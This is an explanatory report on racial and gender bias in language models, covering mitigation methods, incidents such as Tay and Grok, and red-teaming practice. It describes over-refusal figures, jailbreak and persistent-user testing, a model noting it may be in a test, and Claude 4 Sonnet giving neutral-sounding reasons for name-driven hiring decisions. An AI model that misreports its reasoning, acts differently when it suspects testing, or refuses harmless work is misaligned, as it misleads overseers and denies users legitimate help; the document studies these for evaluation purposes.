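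Developers can also rebalance the data without deleting anything. One method copies each sentence and swaps the gendered words, so that "the doctor finished his shift" also appears as "the doctor finished her shift". Jieyu Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, tried this on software that works out whom a pronoun refers to. The software had scored about 21 points higher, out of 100, when the right answer fitted a stereotype about jobs. Swapping, combined with a correction to how the software represents individual words, removed the gap with little loss of accuracy on ordinary text. But swapping is easy only when words come in pairs, such as "his" and "her". Dialects are much harder to rebalance because they differ in grammar as well as vocabulary.

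### Preference training

Preference training changes how a model answers without changing its original training data. In its first form, people judged the answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) tested this on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. When the prompt asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When users asked for toxic text, InstructGPT wrote more of it than GPT-3 did, because it had learned to follow instructions, including bad ones. It was also no better than GPT-3 on two tests of stereotypes.

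In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model in two stages. They gave it a short list of written principles and had it do most of the judging of responses itself.

1. The model answered a harmful request, such as one for insults about an ethnic group. It then criticised its own answer in light of a principle, for instance by looking for anything racist, sexist or dangerous, and rewrote it. The researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers.
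2. The new model wrote pairs of answers, and an AI model chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices trained a reward model, which then scored further answers during a final round of training.

People who compared the results judged this model less harmful and less evasive than one trained on human ratings of harm. The earlier model often avoided harm by declining to engage, while the new one tended to explain its objection. Changing the standard also took less work, since a developer could edit a sentence instead of collecting thousands of new ratings. The main problem was that the model became preachy and added stock reassurances to its answers when the researchers trained it for too long. Anthropic still trains its models towards a written constitution, though its card for Fable 5.1 doesn't separate the effect of that training from the rest.

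OpenAI publishes a separate score for hateful content, which is the share of answers that don't break the company's policy on hate and harassment. This gives some idea of what training achieves without outside filters.

| Model | Share of answers within the policy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | 82.7% |

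OpenAI built the test from difficult conversations in which its existing models had not yet given ideal answers, and ran it without the safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT. The scores therefore don't mean that ChatGPT produces hate in a sixth of its conversations. On a separate test with images, GPT-5.5 Instant stayed within the policy on hate 97.9% of the time.

Newer models don't consistently score better. On the hate test, the share of answers that broke the policy rose from 9.6% for GPT-5.3 to 17.3% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls the two models comparable because the difference is not statistically significant. But a gap that wide would be significant in a test with several hundred prompts, so the hate test must be fairly small, and it could miss or exaggerate a real decline.

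Preference training also does little about covert bias, such as the prejudice against dialects that Hofmann and colleagues found.

### Standing instructions

A system prompt can change a model's behaviour without retraining. In September 2026, Anthropic measured how much this can add to training in Claude Fable 5.1. The company sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages and counted how often its answer did not help with the harm. It also sent sensitive but harmless requests and counted refusals. It ran each test once without a system prompt, as outside developers can use the model, and once with the one from its own chat app.

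| Model | Harmless answers to harmful requests, without and with the system prompt | Refusals of harmless requests, without and with the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% → 99.53% | 0% → 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% → 98.54% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% → 99.20% | 0.59% → 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% → 99.54% | 0.01% → 0.59% |

For Fable 5.1, the instructions cut harmful answers from 5.33% to 0.47%, a 91% reduction. Over-refusal (declining harmless requests) rose by about a third of a percentage point.

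Whether that is a good trade depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 sensitive requests are harmful. The system prompt then prevents about five harmful answers and causes about 34 needless refusals, or about seven for each harmful answer prevented. That may be worthwhile if the harm is serious and refused users can rephrase their questions, but it might not be if the harm is mild rudeness.

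These figures cover many policy areas besides hate, including illegal drugs, eating disorders and violence, so a model could do well on average while handling racist requests badly. Much of Fable 5.1's shortfall without a system prompt came from drug questions, where it often declined the explicit request but then gave details about safer use. Anthropic graded such answers strictly, even when they discouraged drug use. The tests also left out the company's live monitoring. They used single requests, although Anthropic's reviewers saw the model's judgement worsen in some longer conversations.

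Results for later models follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model gave slightly fewer harmless answers than Opus 5, again mainly because of drug questions, and rarely refused needlessly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 in November.

Over-refusal used to be much worse. For a test called *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright with its original system prompt, which urged caution, and 14% without it. The prompts were designed to provoke mistaken refusals, so these percentages aren't comparable with Anthropic's. They do show that a cautious instruction can make a model react to alarming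 words and ignore their meaning.

Users of chatbots that other companies build on Claude don't necessarily get this protection, because those companies write their own system prompts. Anthropic encourages them to include safety instructions.

### Telling a model to ignore dialect

Treating people equally is a less clear task for a model than refusing a request for racist jokes, because the model must correct a tendency that its answers may not reveal. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) tested equal-treatment instructions on three models. They wrote 15 sentences in both standard American English and African American English and asked the models to describe the writer, suggest a job for them, or judge their trustworthiness.

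The models answered under four conditions. The first had no system prompt. In the second, a system prompt told the model that it was an unbiased analyst and should ignore dialect. In the third, the model was asked to reason step by step about whether it was judging what the person said or how they said it. In the fourth, one copy of the model wrote an answer, another looked for stereotypes in it, and a third revised it. A separate language model then scored every answer for bias from 1 to 10. The table shows how much higher the average score was for African American English.

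| Condition | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 2.03 | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| Told to ignore dialect | 0.67 | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| Told to reason about bias | 0.68 | 1.95 | 0.30 |
| Write, criticise and revise | 0.38 | 0.51 | −0.04 |

The same instruction cut Claude's gap by two-thirds but widened Llama's by almost a quarter. Llama did even worse with reasoning, trusting 14 of the 15 writers of standard English and only 2 of the 15 writers of African American English. Claude improved with reasoning partly by declining the task, for instance by refusing to guess the writer's name. Declining is sensible here, but it wouldn't help an employer who needs a decision about every applicant.

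Having the model criticise and revise its answer gave the smallest gap in all three models. But it takes three model calls instead of one, which makes each answer slower and more expensive.

This study is small, and its scores are rough. They came from a language model, which may share the prejudices it was scoring. Some of the sentence pairs barely differ. In one pair, both sentences begin "Things ain't easy", and the "standard" version differs only in using "doing" instead of "doin". The scores are good enough to show that an instruction can backfire, but not to predict how well one will work in another model.

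### Classifiers around the model

Developers can also use separate classifiers to screen a model's inputs and outputs. One classifier checks the user's request and can block it before the model answers. Another checks the answer, often while the model is still generating it, and can cut it off. Developers can update these classifiers without retraining the model, and a user who gets the model to produce harmful content still has to get past them.

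The best published figures on countermeasures come from work on weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic trained filters on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block. They sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet 10,000 artificial prompts designed to get round its safeguards. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them. The filters increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the system by about 24%.

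Filters may work less well for hate than for weapons, because the same slur can be an attack, a quotation or a joke between friends, while a recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous whoever asks for it. A filter that misread African American English, as some moderation classifiers do, would also block harmless requests from Black users more often. Anthropic's over-refusal rate wouldn't show this, because it isn't broken down by dialect.

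Even a well-funded developer can set a filter too strictly. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked on Claude Fable 5 by about 85%, because so many were false alarms. Anthropic kept the blocks on work with obvious dangers, such as virology. The cyber filters on Fable 5.1 also still stop some harmless work, which the company accepts in order to have a wider safety margin.

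### Anti-bias instructions in realistic hiring tasks

An output filter can't catch discrimination in a decision. If a model screens job applicants and answers "No" to one of them, the answer contains nothing offensive for the filter to block. The bias appears only when someone submits the same application under another name and compares the answers.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real CVs from the information technology sector and asked whether to offer each candidate an interview. They changed only the names, to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

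In a simple version of the task, similar to those in earlier research, the warnings worked. The four models with downloadable weights had racial gaps in interview rates of about 2 percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11, although the warnings hadn't changed. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

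All the significant gaps favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Tests of word associations and dialect would suggest the opposite. The result fits the idea that training has overcorrected for groups that a model can easily identify. The researchers suspected that phrases about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but removing those phrases left the gaps about as large.

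Small changes to the task made the bias disappear and return. When the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, the gap vanished in the test with Meta's description. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. So an employer who found no bias with one version of a prompt would know little about whether the next version produces it.

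The models' explanations didn't help either. The researchers examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender and always gave a neutral justification. A manager reading those explanations one at a time would have had no reason to suspect bias.

Developers could instead remove names from applications, but models can infer race from other details. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college alumni network. The models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges differ in more than the race of their students, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

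### Editing what the model represents

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the information from the model's calculations. As a language model processes text, each layer represents every word as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in these numbers, much as "north" is a direction on a map. How far the activations lie along that direction indicates how strongly the concept is present.

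To find the direction for race, the researchers gave the model invented scenarios that were the same except for the person's race, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, is the direction. They repeated this for gender. While the model screened CVs, they moved every set of activations to the midpoint between the groups:

new activations = old activations − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

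Suppose the average position is 3 for Black people and −1 for white people, so the midpoint is 1. If one applicant's CV is at 2.6 and another's is at −0.8, the edit subtracts 1.6 from the first and adds 1.8 to the second, so both end up at 1. Later layers can no longer use that direction to tell the applicants apart, while information at right angles to it, such as programming experience, stays the same. The edit applies at every word and in every layer.

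It reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college, even though the researchers had found the direction using invented scenarios that didn't mention colleges. This is the best evidence that the models had been inferring race from the colleges. Earlier researchers who tried to edit out race had removed only about half the bias, and their edits carried over poorly from one prompt to another.

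The cost varied between models. The table shows scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, before and after the edit.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

The loss of 3.7 points in the smallest Gemma model is large enough to matter. A cruder edit, which set the position to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. The overall share of applicants the models accepted in the unbiased tests changed by at most 1.8 points.

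This edit requires access to the model's internal numbers, so Karvonen and Marks tested it on the four downloadable models and not on GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, where only the developer could apply it. They treated race as Black or white and gender as male or female. Each further characteristic, such as age or disability, would need its own direction, and some may not have one that is as easy to find. Most of their prompts lacked a detailed job description, which real screening software would have.

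A developer would also have to decide when to switch the edit on. Race and gender should make no difference to a hiring decision, but a medical chatbot may need to account for a patient's sex, and a model used to investigate discrimination has to distinguish between the groups.

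## Why have released products still produced racist output?

Released products have produced racist or historically false output when they copied hostile users, drew on misleading web text, or applied a correction where it made no sense. Late changes to a product can also cause such output. xAI traced Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 to instructions that had gone live the night before. Companies usually removed the worst output within days of complaints, but outsiders could rarely check the companies' explanations.

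### Tay learns from Twitter

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to talk like a good-natured young American woman. Within hours it was repeating users' racist remarks and then writing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reports that Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours.

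Microsoft blamed Tay's racist output on a coordinated effort by some users. The exchanges were public, so anyone could check part of this explanation. But it doesn't explain why Tay went beyond repeating what users told it. Microsoft said it would bring Tay back only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent. Any public chatbot will meet hostile users, so one that fails on its first day was not ready for release.

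### Gemini's historical images

Google's Gemini chatbot failed in the opposite direction. After Google added a feature for drawing people in early February 2024, Gemini depicted America's Founding Fathers and Nazi-era German soldiers as people of colour, according to AllSides' *Google apologizes for 'missing the mark' after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (2024). Users also complained that it refused to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Google disabled the feature on 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

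The next day, Google executive Raghavan named two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity, but the tuning failed to allow for prompts where a range is plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

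The tuning addressed a real problem, since image generators tend to draw white people by default. But a correction that ignores context can make some pictures worse. If a generator picks each person's ethnicity at random from four equally likely groups, one of them white, it will produce a reasonable mix for "four people walking dogs". For four German soldiers in 1943, the chance that all of them are white is only 1 in 256, so almost every picture would be wrong.

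Users could confirm the problem by trying historical and modern prompts. They couldn't check its cause, because Raghavan didn't say whether "tuning" meant extra training or hidden instructions added to each prompt. Google promised to test the feature extensively before turning it back on. In 2025, Gemini's text model still overcorrected, though more mildly, by making most of its fictional software developers women.

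### Grok matches the tone of the thread

On 8 July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update from the night before that had accidentally restored old instructions on how to respond to users' posts, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

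To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments in which engineers remove parts of a system and see what changes. Its statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, blamed three instructions:

- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct".
- It should reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering.
- It should reply like a human and keep the post engaging.

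Telling a chatbot to match the tone of a conversation is harmless when the conversation is friendly, but in an abusive thread it produces more abuse, and each hateful reply gives the chatbot more to imitate. xAI also said that pushing Grok to be engaging led it to ignore its "core values" in some cases. Ranking feeds by engagement creates a similar problem.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had given a simpler explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". That can't fully explain the output, because Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. xAI's later account fits those cases better, since Grok could have picked up the tone from earlier posts in a thread.

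xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. Anyone can therefore check whether the three instructions are still there. But confirming that they caused the posts would mean running the old instructions on the same version of Grok. Musk had also announced a "significantly" improved Grok a few days earlier, and outsiders can't rule out that this contributed.

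Even the apology's authorship was slightly unclear, because xAI published it from the account Grok uses for its replies. Maginative (2025) treats it as an official company statement. Grok's later replies to users gave a bug as the cause, but a chatbot's description of its own failure may just repeat what the company has published.

Tests xAI ran on Grok before that night could not have covered the restored instructions. A good system prompt prevented most of Claude Fable 5.1's harmful answers, so a bad change to a system prompt can plausibly do great damage. Developers need to repeat their safety tests when they change the instructions, even if the model stays the same.

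### "I'm alone with…"

In August 2026, users noticed that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, gave different advice depending on who the user said they were alone with. *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice"* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026) confirmed a Reddit user's examples on 20 August. *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans* (Saliou, 2026) describes a video that the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted three days later, comparing the advice about an Italian with the advice about an Algerian. The table also includes examples from *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026) and Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim*.

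| Person named in the search | Advice in the summary |
|---|---|
| African | If you feel unsafe, lock the door, move somewhere safe and call the emergency services |
| Briton | Make a cup of tea |
| Algerian (in French) | If you feel in danger, call the police or text an emergency number |
| Italian (in French) | Enjoy the Italian charm, but trust your intuition if you feel unsafe |
| Muslim | If you feel unsafe, leave the area or call 911 |
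| Israeli | An Israeli is an individual like anyone else |
| Haitian | Nationality makes no difference |

As in the hiring tests, the prejudice in these answers appears only when someone changes the group and compares the answers. None of them contains a slur or says that a group is dangerous, so a toxicity classifier would probably miss the prejudice.

Google agreed on 20 August that the results "aren't what they should be" and said it was working on improvements. Hajdari reports that by 26 August the same searches produced generic replies or requests for more context. It isn't publicly known when the warnings began, so they may have appeared for much longer than a week.

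### Did the word "alone" cause the warnings?

Google told Futurism, which published the first report, that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag (Drecksler, 2026, *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews*). This may be true, but it can't fully explain the results, because the search about a Briton contained the same word.

Suppose the system gives emergency advice when its estimate of danger passes 0.5. "I'm alone with" adds 0.4 to both searches. "Briton" adds 0.05 and "Algerian" adds 0.15, because the model has learned to associate Algerians with crime. The search about a Briton scores 0.45 and returns advice about tea, while the search about an Algerian scores 0.55 and returns a police number. The safety flag on "I'm alone with" brings both searches close to the threshold, and the learned association with crime pushes only the second over it.

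Like Gemini's tuning for diversity, such a flag is a sensible precaution applied without enough context. A search engine should offer an emergency number to someone who is alone with an attacker, but the word "alone" is only weak evidence of danger, and mentioning a nationality adds none.

Google also said the "inconsistent warnings aren't unique to any one group". In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, Mitra (2026) reproduced the warning about Muslims but got none for Christians or Hindus, although other users reported harmful answers about other religions. Mitra, who researches search systems, thinks the answers almost certainly vary with the user's location and the time of the search, and that Google may also pick among possible answers at random.

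Random variation makes pairs of screenshots weak evidence. Suppose 20% of searches produce a warning, whichever group they name. Someone who searches once for each of two groups will get a warning about only the first group 16% of the time (0.2 × 0.8), and people are more likely to share that result than two similar answers. But chance alone would produce about as many warnings about Norwegians as about Somalis, and the published examples mostly run in one direction. Measuring the gap reliably would require many searches for each group, from several places.

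### Similar answers from three chatbots

Saliou, writing for the French technology site Next, extended the comedian's test to Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. To varying degrees, all three gave more favourable answers about the Western nationalities tested than about several African ones. They also all portrayed Roma people as dangerous.

The other two companies' chatbots don't use Google's safety flag, so the flag can't be the only cause of the pattern. The web text that all three companies use for training is a more likely shared cause. Hofmann and colleagues also suggest that developers mainly remove the prejudices they know to look for. The result for Roma people fits this suggestion, as Saliou notes that anti-Roma racism is common but little recognised.

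According to Hajdari, Gemini answered the bare statement "I'm alone with…", while ChatGPT and Claude gave comparable answers only when the journalists rephrased it as a direct question. Asking what to do about a person already implies that there is a problem. The test shows that all three systems can produce the stereotype, but an ordinary user of ChatGPT or Claude might be less likely to encounter it.

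### Answers that accept the question's premise

AI Overviews misinterpreted some searches before August. In May 2026 they treated words such as "ignore" as commands when people only wanted a definition, and Google admitted that they were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" (Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026)). In June a search for "you mean a lot to me" produced a reply that seemed flirtatious, according to Mehta (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*. "I'm alone with a Somali" could likewise look like a message from a worried person, and mentioning the nationality implies that it is the reason for the worry.

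A good answer would reject that premise, as the one about Haitians did. But summaries sometimes accept the assumptions in a search. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, tried searches slanted towards conspiracy theories, including some about "15-minute cities", a plan to put shops and services within a short walk of people's homes. For those, 12.5% of the summaries presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. Tay and Grok went further and adopted the hostility of the people they were answering.

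### Prejudice from retrieved pages

Google's AI Overviews draw on search results as well as what a model learned in training. According to Google's *How AI Overviews in Search Work*, a customised Gemini model works with the company's search and ranking systems, and the summaries link to web pages. A model that behaves well in tests can therefore give a prejudiced answer when the search system supplies different text.

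Google blamed text from web pages in July 2026, after people compared its AI answers on whether it was acceptable to want only a white doctor or only a black one. The answers differed in style, and Katie Miller, a former US vice-presidential communications director, called the result "peak woke". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) reports Google's reply that the answer seemed to be "picking up particular web pages" and that Gemini alone did not produce it. Outsiders can partly check this by reading the linked pages and asking Gemini the same question. Even if the explanation is right, Google's software chose those pages and wrote the summary.

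Source quality is part of the problem. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reports that the search answers treated forum and social media posts as comparable to medical institutions and peer-reviewed research. But using only reputable sources would not solve everything. When the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell asked in 2024 how many US presidents had been Muslim, Google's AI summary falsely named Barack Obama. Frontline reports that it cited a chapter by historians in an academic book, which did not support the claim. A model can mistake a discussion of a prejudice for an endorsement of it, and scholarly books about racism contain many such discussions.

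### Checking Google's fix

Google said in 2024 that it makes updates that help with broad sets of queries and doesn't "fix" them one by one, according to Search Engine Land. The August repair looked narrower at first. Drecksler reports that searches naming nationalities returned neutral results after Futurism contacted the company, but one about a person from the American city of Virginia Beach still produced the warning. The French video also appeared after that first repair, so Google may initially have missed searches in other languages, though the comedian may have recorded it earlier.

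The new answers are also hard to interpret. Islam Channel found that the summary now described being alone with a Muslim as "completely normal" and mentioned the controversy over AI Overviews. It had evidently drawn on information about the failure, perhaps from news reports, so some of the improvement could have come from new web pages, without any change to Google's software.

Google is unlikely to settle the matter. When asked about misleading health summaries, it said it does not comment on individual removals from Search, according to Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*. Outsiders could still test the repair by trying situations the news reports did not mention, such as sharing a lift or a taxi with someone, and changing only the person's nationality. If the warnings returned for the same groups, the repair would have covered only the publicised wording and left the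 underlying association in place.

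## What can adversarial testing find, and what does it miss?

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, can uncover failures that a fixed set of questions would miss, including stereotypes that only people from a particular country would recognise. It can't show how often a system fails in ordinary use, and finding no failures doesn't prove that a system is safe. Graders often disagree about what counts as harm, and there is little public evidence on whether fixes last.

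### From a suspected harm to a retest

After withdrawing Tay, Microsoft wrote that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Red teaming is meant to find such oversights before the public does. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 generative AI products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team works.

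The team starts with a harm the product could cause and works backwards to how it might happen. It then decides whether to imitate an attacker trying to defeat the safeguards or an ordinary user who comes across harmful output by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the accidental case is probably worse, even if the output is the same. People or software send the prompts, and graders check the replies against a written policy.

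The red team only reports problems, and the product's developers fix them. Because a fix can create new problems, Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of testing and fixing.

In one test, the team checked an image generator for gender bias. They wrote prompts describing office scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without mentioning gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Even with 50 pictures, the margin of error is up to 14 percentage points. Microsoft published four representative pictures but not the totals, so readers can't tell how large the bias was.

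### Crowdworkers and software

Two studies from 2022 show what human and automated testers each do well. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 American crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies from Anthropic's chatbots. The workers chose their own topics, picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn, and rated their overall success from 0 to 4. The researchers used the workers' picks to train a model to score harm, then used that model to build safer chatbots.

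The crowdworkers exposed a weakness that tests with fixed prompts had missed. Showing a model examples of helpful and harmless conversations had made it much less toxic in those earlier tests, but it made no clear difference when people were trying to provoke the model. Preference training did help, especially in larger models.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model instead of human testers to write half a million questions for a DeepMind chatbot. A classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. The researchers also used generated questions to find groups of people that the chatbot discussed more offensively than others on average, a pattern that no single reply would reveal.

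Software can keep exploiting one weakness, though. When the researchers trained the question-writing model to provoke as much offence as possible, its success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers, who were paid by the task, similarly reused a template.

People and software also found different failures. Paid testers wrote a comparison set in which 36% of the questions were themselves offensive, versus 2.3% of the half million questions the model wrote. Automated testing depends on its classifier, which may miss a prejudice it hasn't learned to recognise.

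Microsoft combines the two approaches. Its software generates variations on a prompt and can check replies for simple problems such as hate speech. Specialists assess replies about subjects such as medicine, where language models' judgments are less reliable.

### Singapore's multilingual bias challenge

Most bias testing is in English and focuses on Western concerns. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised a challenge for the Asia-Pacific region. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes it.

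Experts on language, culture and society from nine countries first chose the prejudices that mattered most in their own countries. The Indian experts added caste to the list, and the Vietnamese experts brought up prejudice against young people. In November, 54 experts tested four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, in English and eight regional languages. The following month, 308 people from seven countries took part online, with Tamil as an additional language option.

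The organisers asked participants to write as ordinary users would and to flag biased replies. Trained annotators then accepted or rejected each one.

| Testers and language | Replies flagged | Accepted as biased | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| Experts, regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |
| Online participants, all languages | 3,104 | 1,887 | 60.8% |

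The last column, which IMDA calls a success rate, shows how often annotators agreed with testers. It doesn't measure how often the models were biased, because it leaves out replies that nobody flagged.

IMDA interprets the gap between English and the regional languages as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English. That is plausible, but the experts may also have written more effective prompts in their own languages. Grading differences could also produce the gap. IMDA's staff and affiliates graded the English replies, while an annotator from each country graded the others, and the English graders may have been stricter about what counted as a failure.

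Microsoft had a more encouraging result with its Phi-3.5 models. Their safety training was only in English, yet their refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. But those are widely used languages, and refusing an openly harmful request is easier than avoiding a local stereotype.

The individual examples are more informative than the totals. One tester asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, which matches local stereotypes about each group. A grader unfamiliar with Singapore could easily miss the stereotyping.

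But if a model assigned one name from each group at random, one story in six would still fit the stereotypes. Repeating the prompt, as Microsoft did with its office scenes, would show whether the pattern was more than chance.

Testers got 86.1% of the accepted replies with a single prompt. The scoring encouraged this, because a success earned three points if it took one prompt and one point if it took three.

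Annotators also struggled with borderline cases. A man from the Indian state of Bihar wanted help finding a partner, and the tester flagged the model's reply because it suggested only cities in Bihar. IMDA thinks the advice may have been reasonable. Other prompts made the model choose between two groups, and it may simply have picked whichever came first.

### A model that plays a persistent user

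A chatbot that refuses a harmful request may still comply later in the conversation. Anthropic tests for this by having one model play the user. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, the company's policy experts specified the user's character, aims and tactics for each test, and Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote the user's messages. Sonnet 5 passed only if it behaved appropriately throughout the conversation under a set of rules for that subject.

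Longer conversations give a model more chances to fail. If each reply has an independent 2% chance of being harmful, about 18% of ten-reply conversations will contain at least one harmful reply. Perez and colleagues also found that one offensive reply tends to lead to more.

In child-safety tests without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 responded harmlessly to 99.95% of single harmful requests but behaved appropriately in only 88% of longer conversations. Most of the failures were less than ideal but not actively harmful. With the system prompt from Anthropic's chat app, the model behaved appropriately in 96% of longer conversations.

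Anthropic's experts judged that Sonnet 5 performed well overall on violent extremism. But in a few cases it was more willing than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, to write persuasive text in a character's voice instead of explaining the subject analytically. The chat app's system prompt reduced this problem.

These tests can still miss tactics that the experts didn't think of. The model may also behave differently because it detects a test. Compared with earlier models, Sonnet 5 much more often mentioned that it might be in a test, and its internal activity appears to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far, but a larger effect would make the model look better in tests than it is in real use.

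### What a clean result proves

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 requests at random from real use, and the model handles all of them acceptably. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is:

chance of no failures = (1 − p)^1,000

If a system's failure rate is about 0.3%, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 trials is 5%. A developer who sees none can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%, but can't conclude that it is zero. At a rate of 0.3%, 10 million requests would produce 30,000 failures. A shortcut for estimating the upper limit is to divide three by the number of trials, provided none of them failed.

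OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how rare real failures can be. The company randomly sampled past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data. It replaced the last reply in each with one from its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had software label the results. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 replies per 100,000 would break its harassment policy.

At a harassment rate of about 0.0086%, a random test of 1,000 replies would find no harassment 92% of the time, yet 10 million replies would include about 860 violations. Ruling out a rate that low would take about 35,000 tested replies with no harassment.

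The 0.3% limit doesn't apply to red teaming, because it assumes independent trials drawn at random from real use. Red teamers choose prompts that they expect to cause trouble, and they learn from each attempt. If 1,000 expert attacks produce no harmful output, ordinary users may see it far less than 0.3% of the time. But the experts may have overlooked a harmless-looking phrase that many people type, such as "I'm alone with". Developers can't tell from the number of failed attacks whether the rate in ordinary use is above or below 0.3%.

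*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same problem affects comparisons between models. A success rate depends on which attacks the testers tried, how they defined success and how they counted attempts. If a prompt produces a harmful reply 2% of the time, a tester who sends it once has a 2% chance of success. With an equally safe model, a tester who sends it 50 times and counts any harmful reply as a success has a 64% chance.

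A single racist reply proves that the system can produce one, even if the tester didn't choose the prompt at random. Red teaming is therefore much better at showing that a problem exists than at showing that it doesn't.

### Is red teaming security theatre?

Companies often cite red teaming as proof that they take safety seriously. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed industry exercises and research and found that the term had no settled meaning. They argue that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", and propose a list of questions that the organisers of any exercise should answer. Ganguli and colleagues had already called for shared standards in 2022, and warned that most organisations have strong reasons not to publish findings that could embarrass them.

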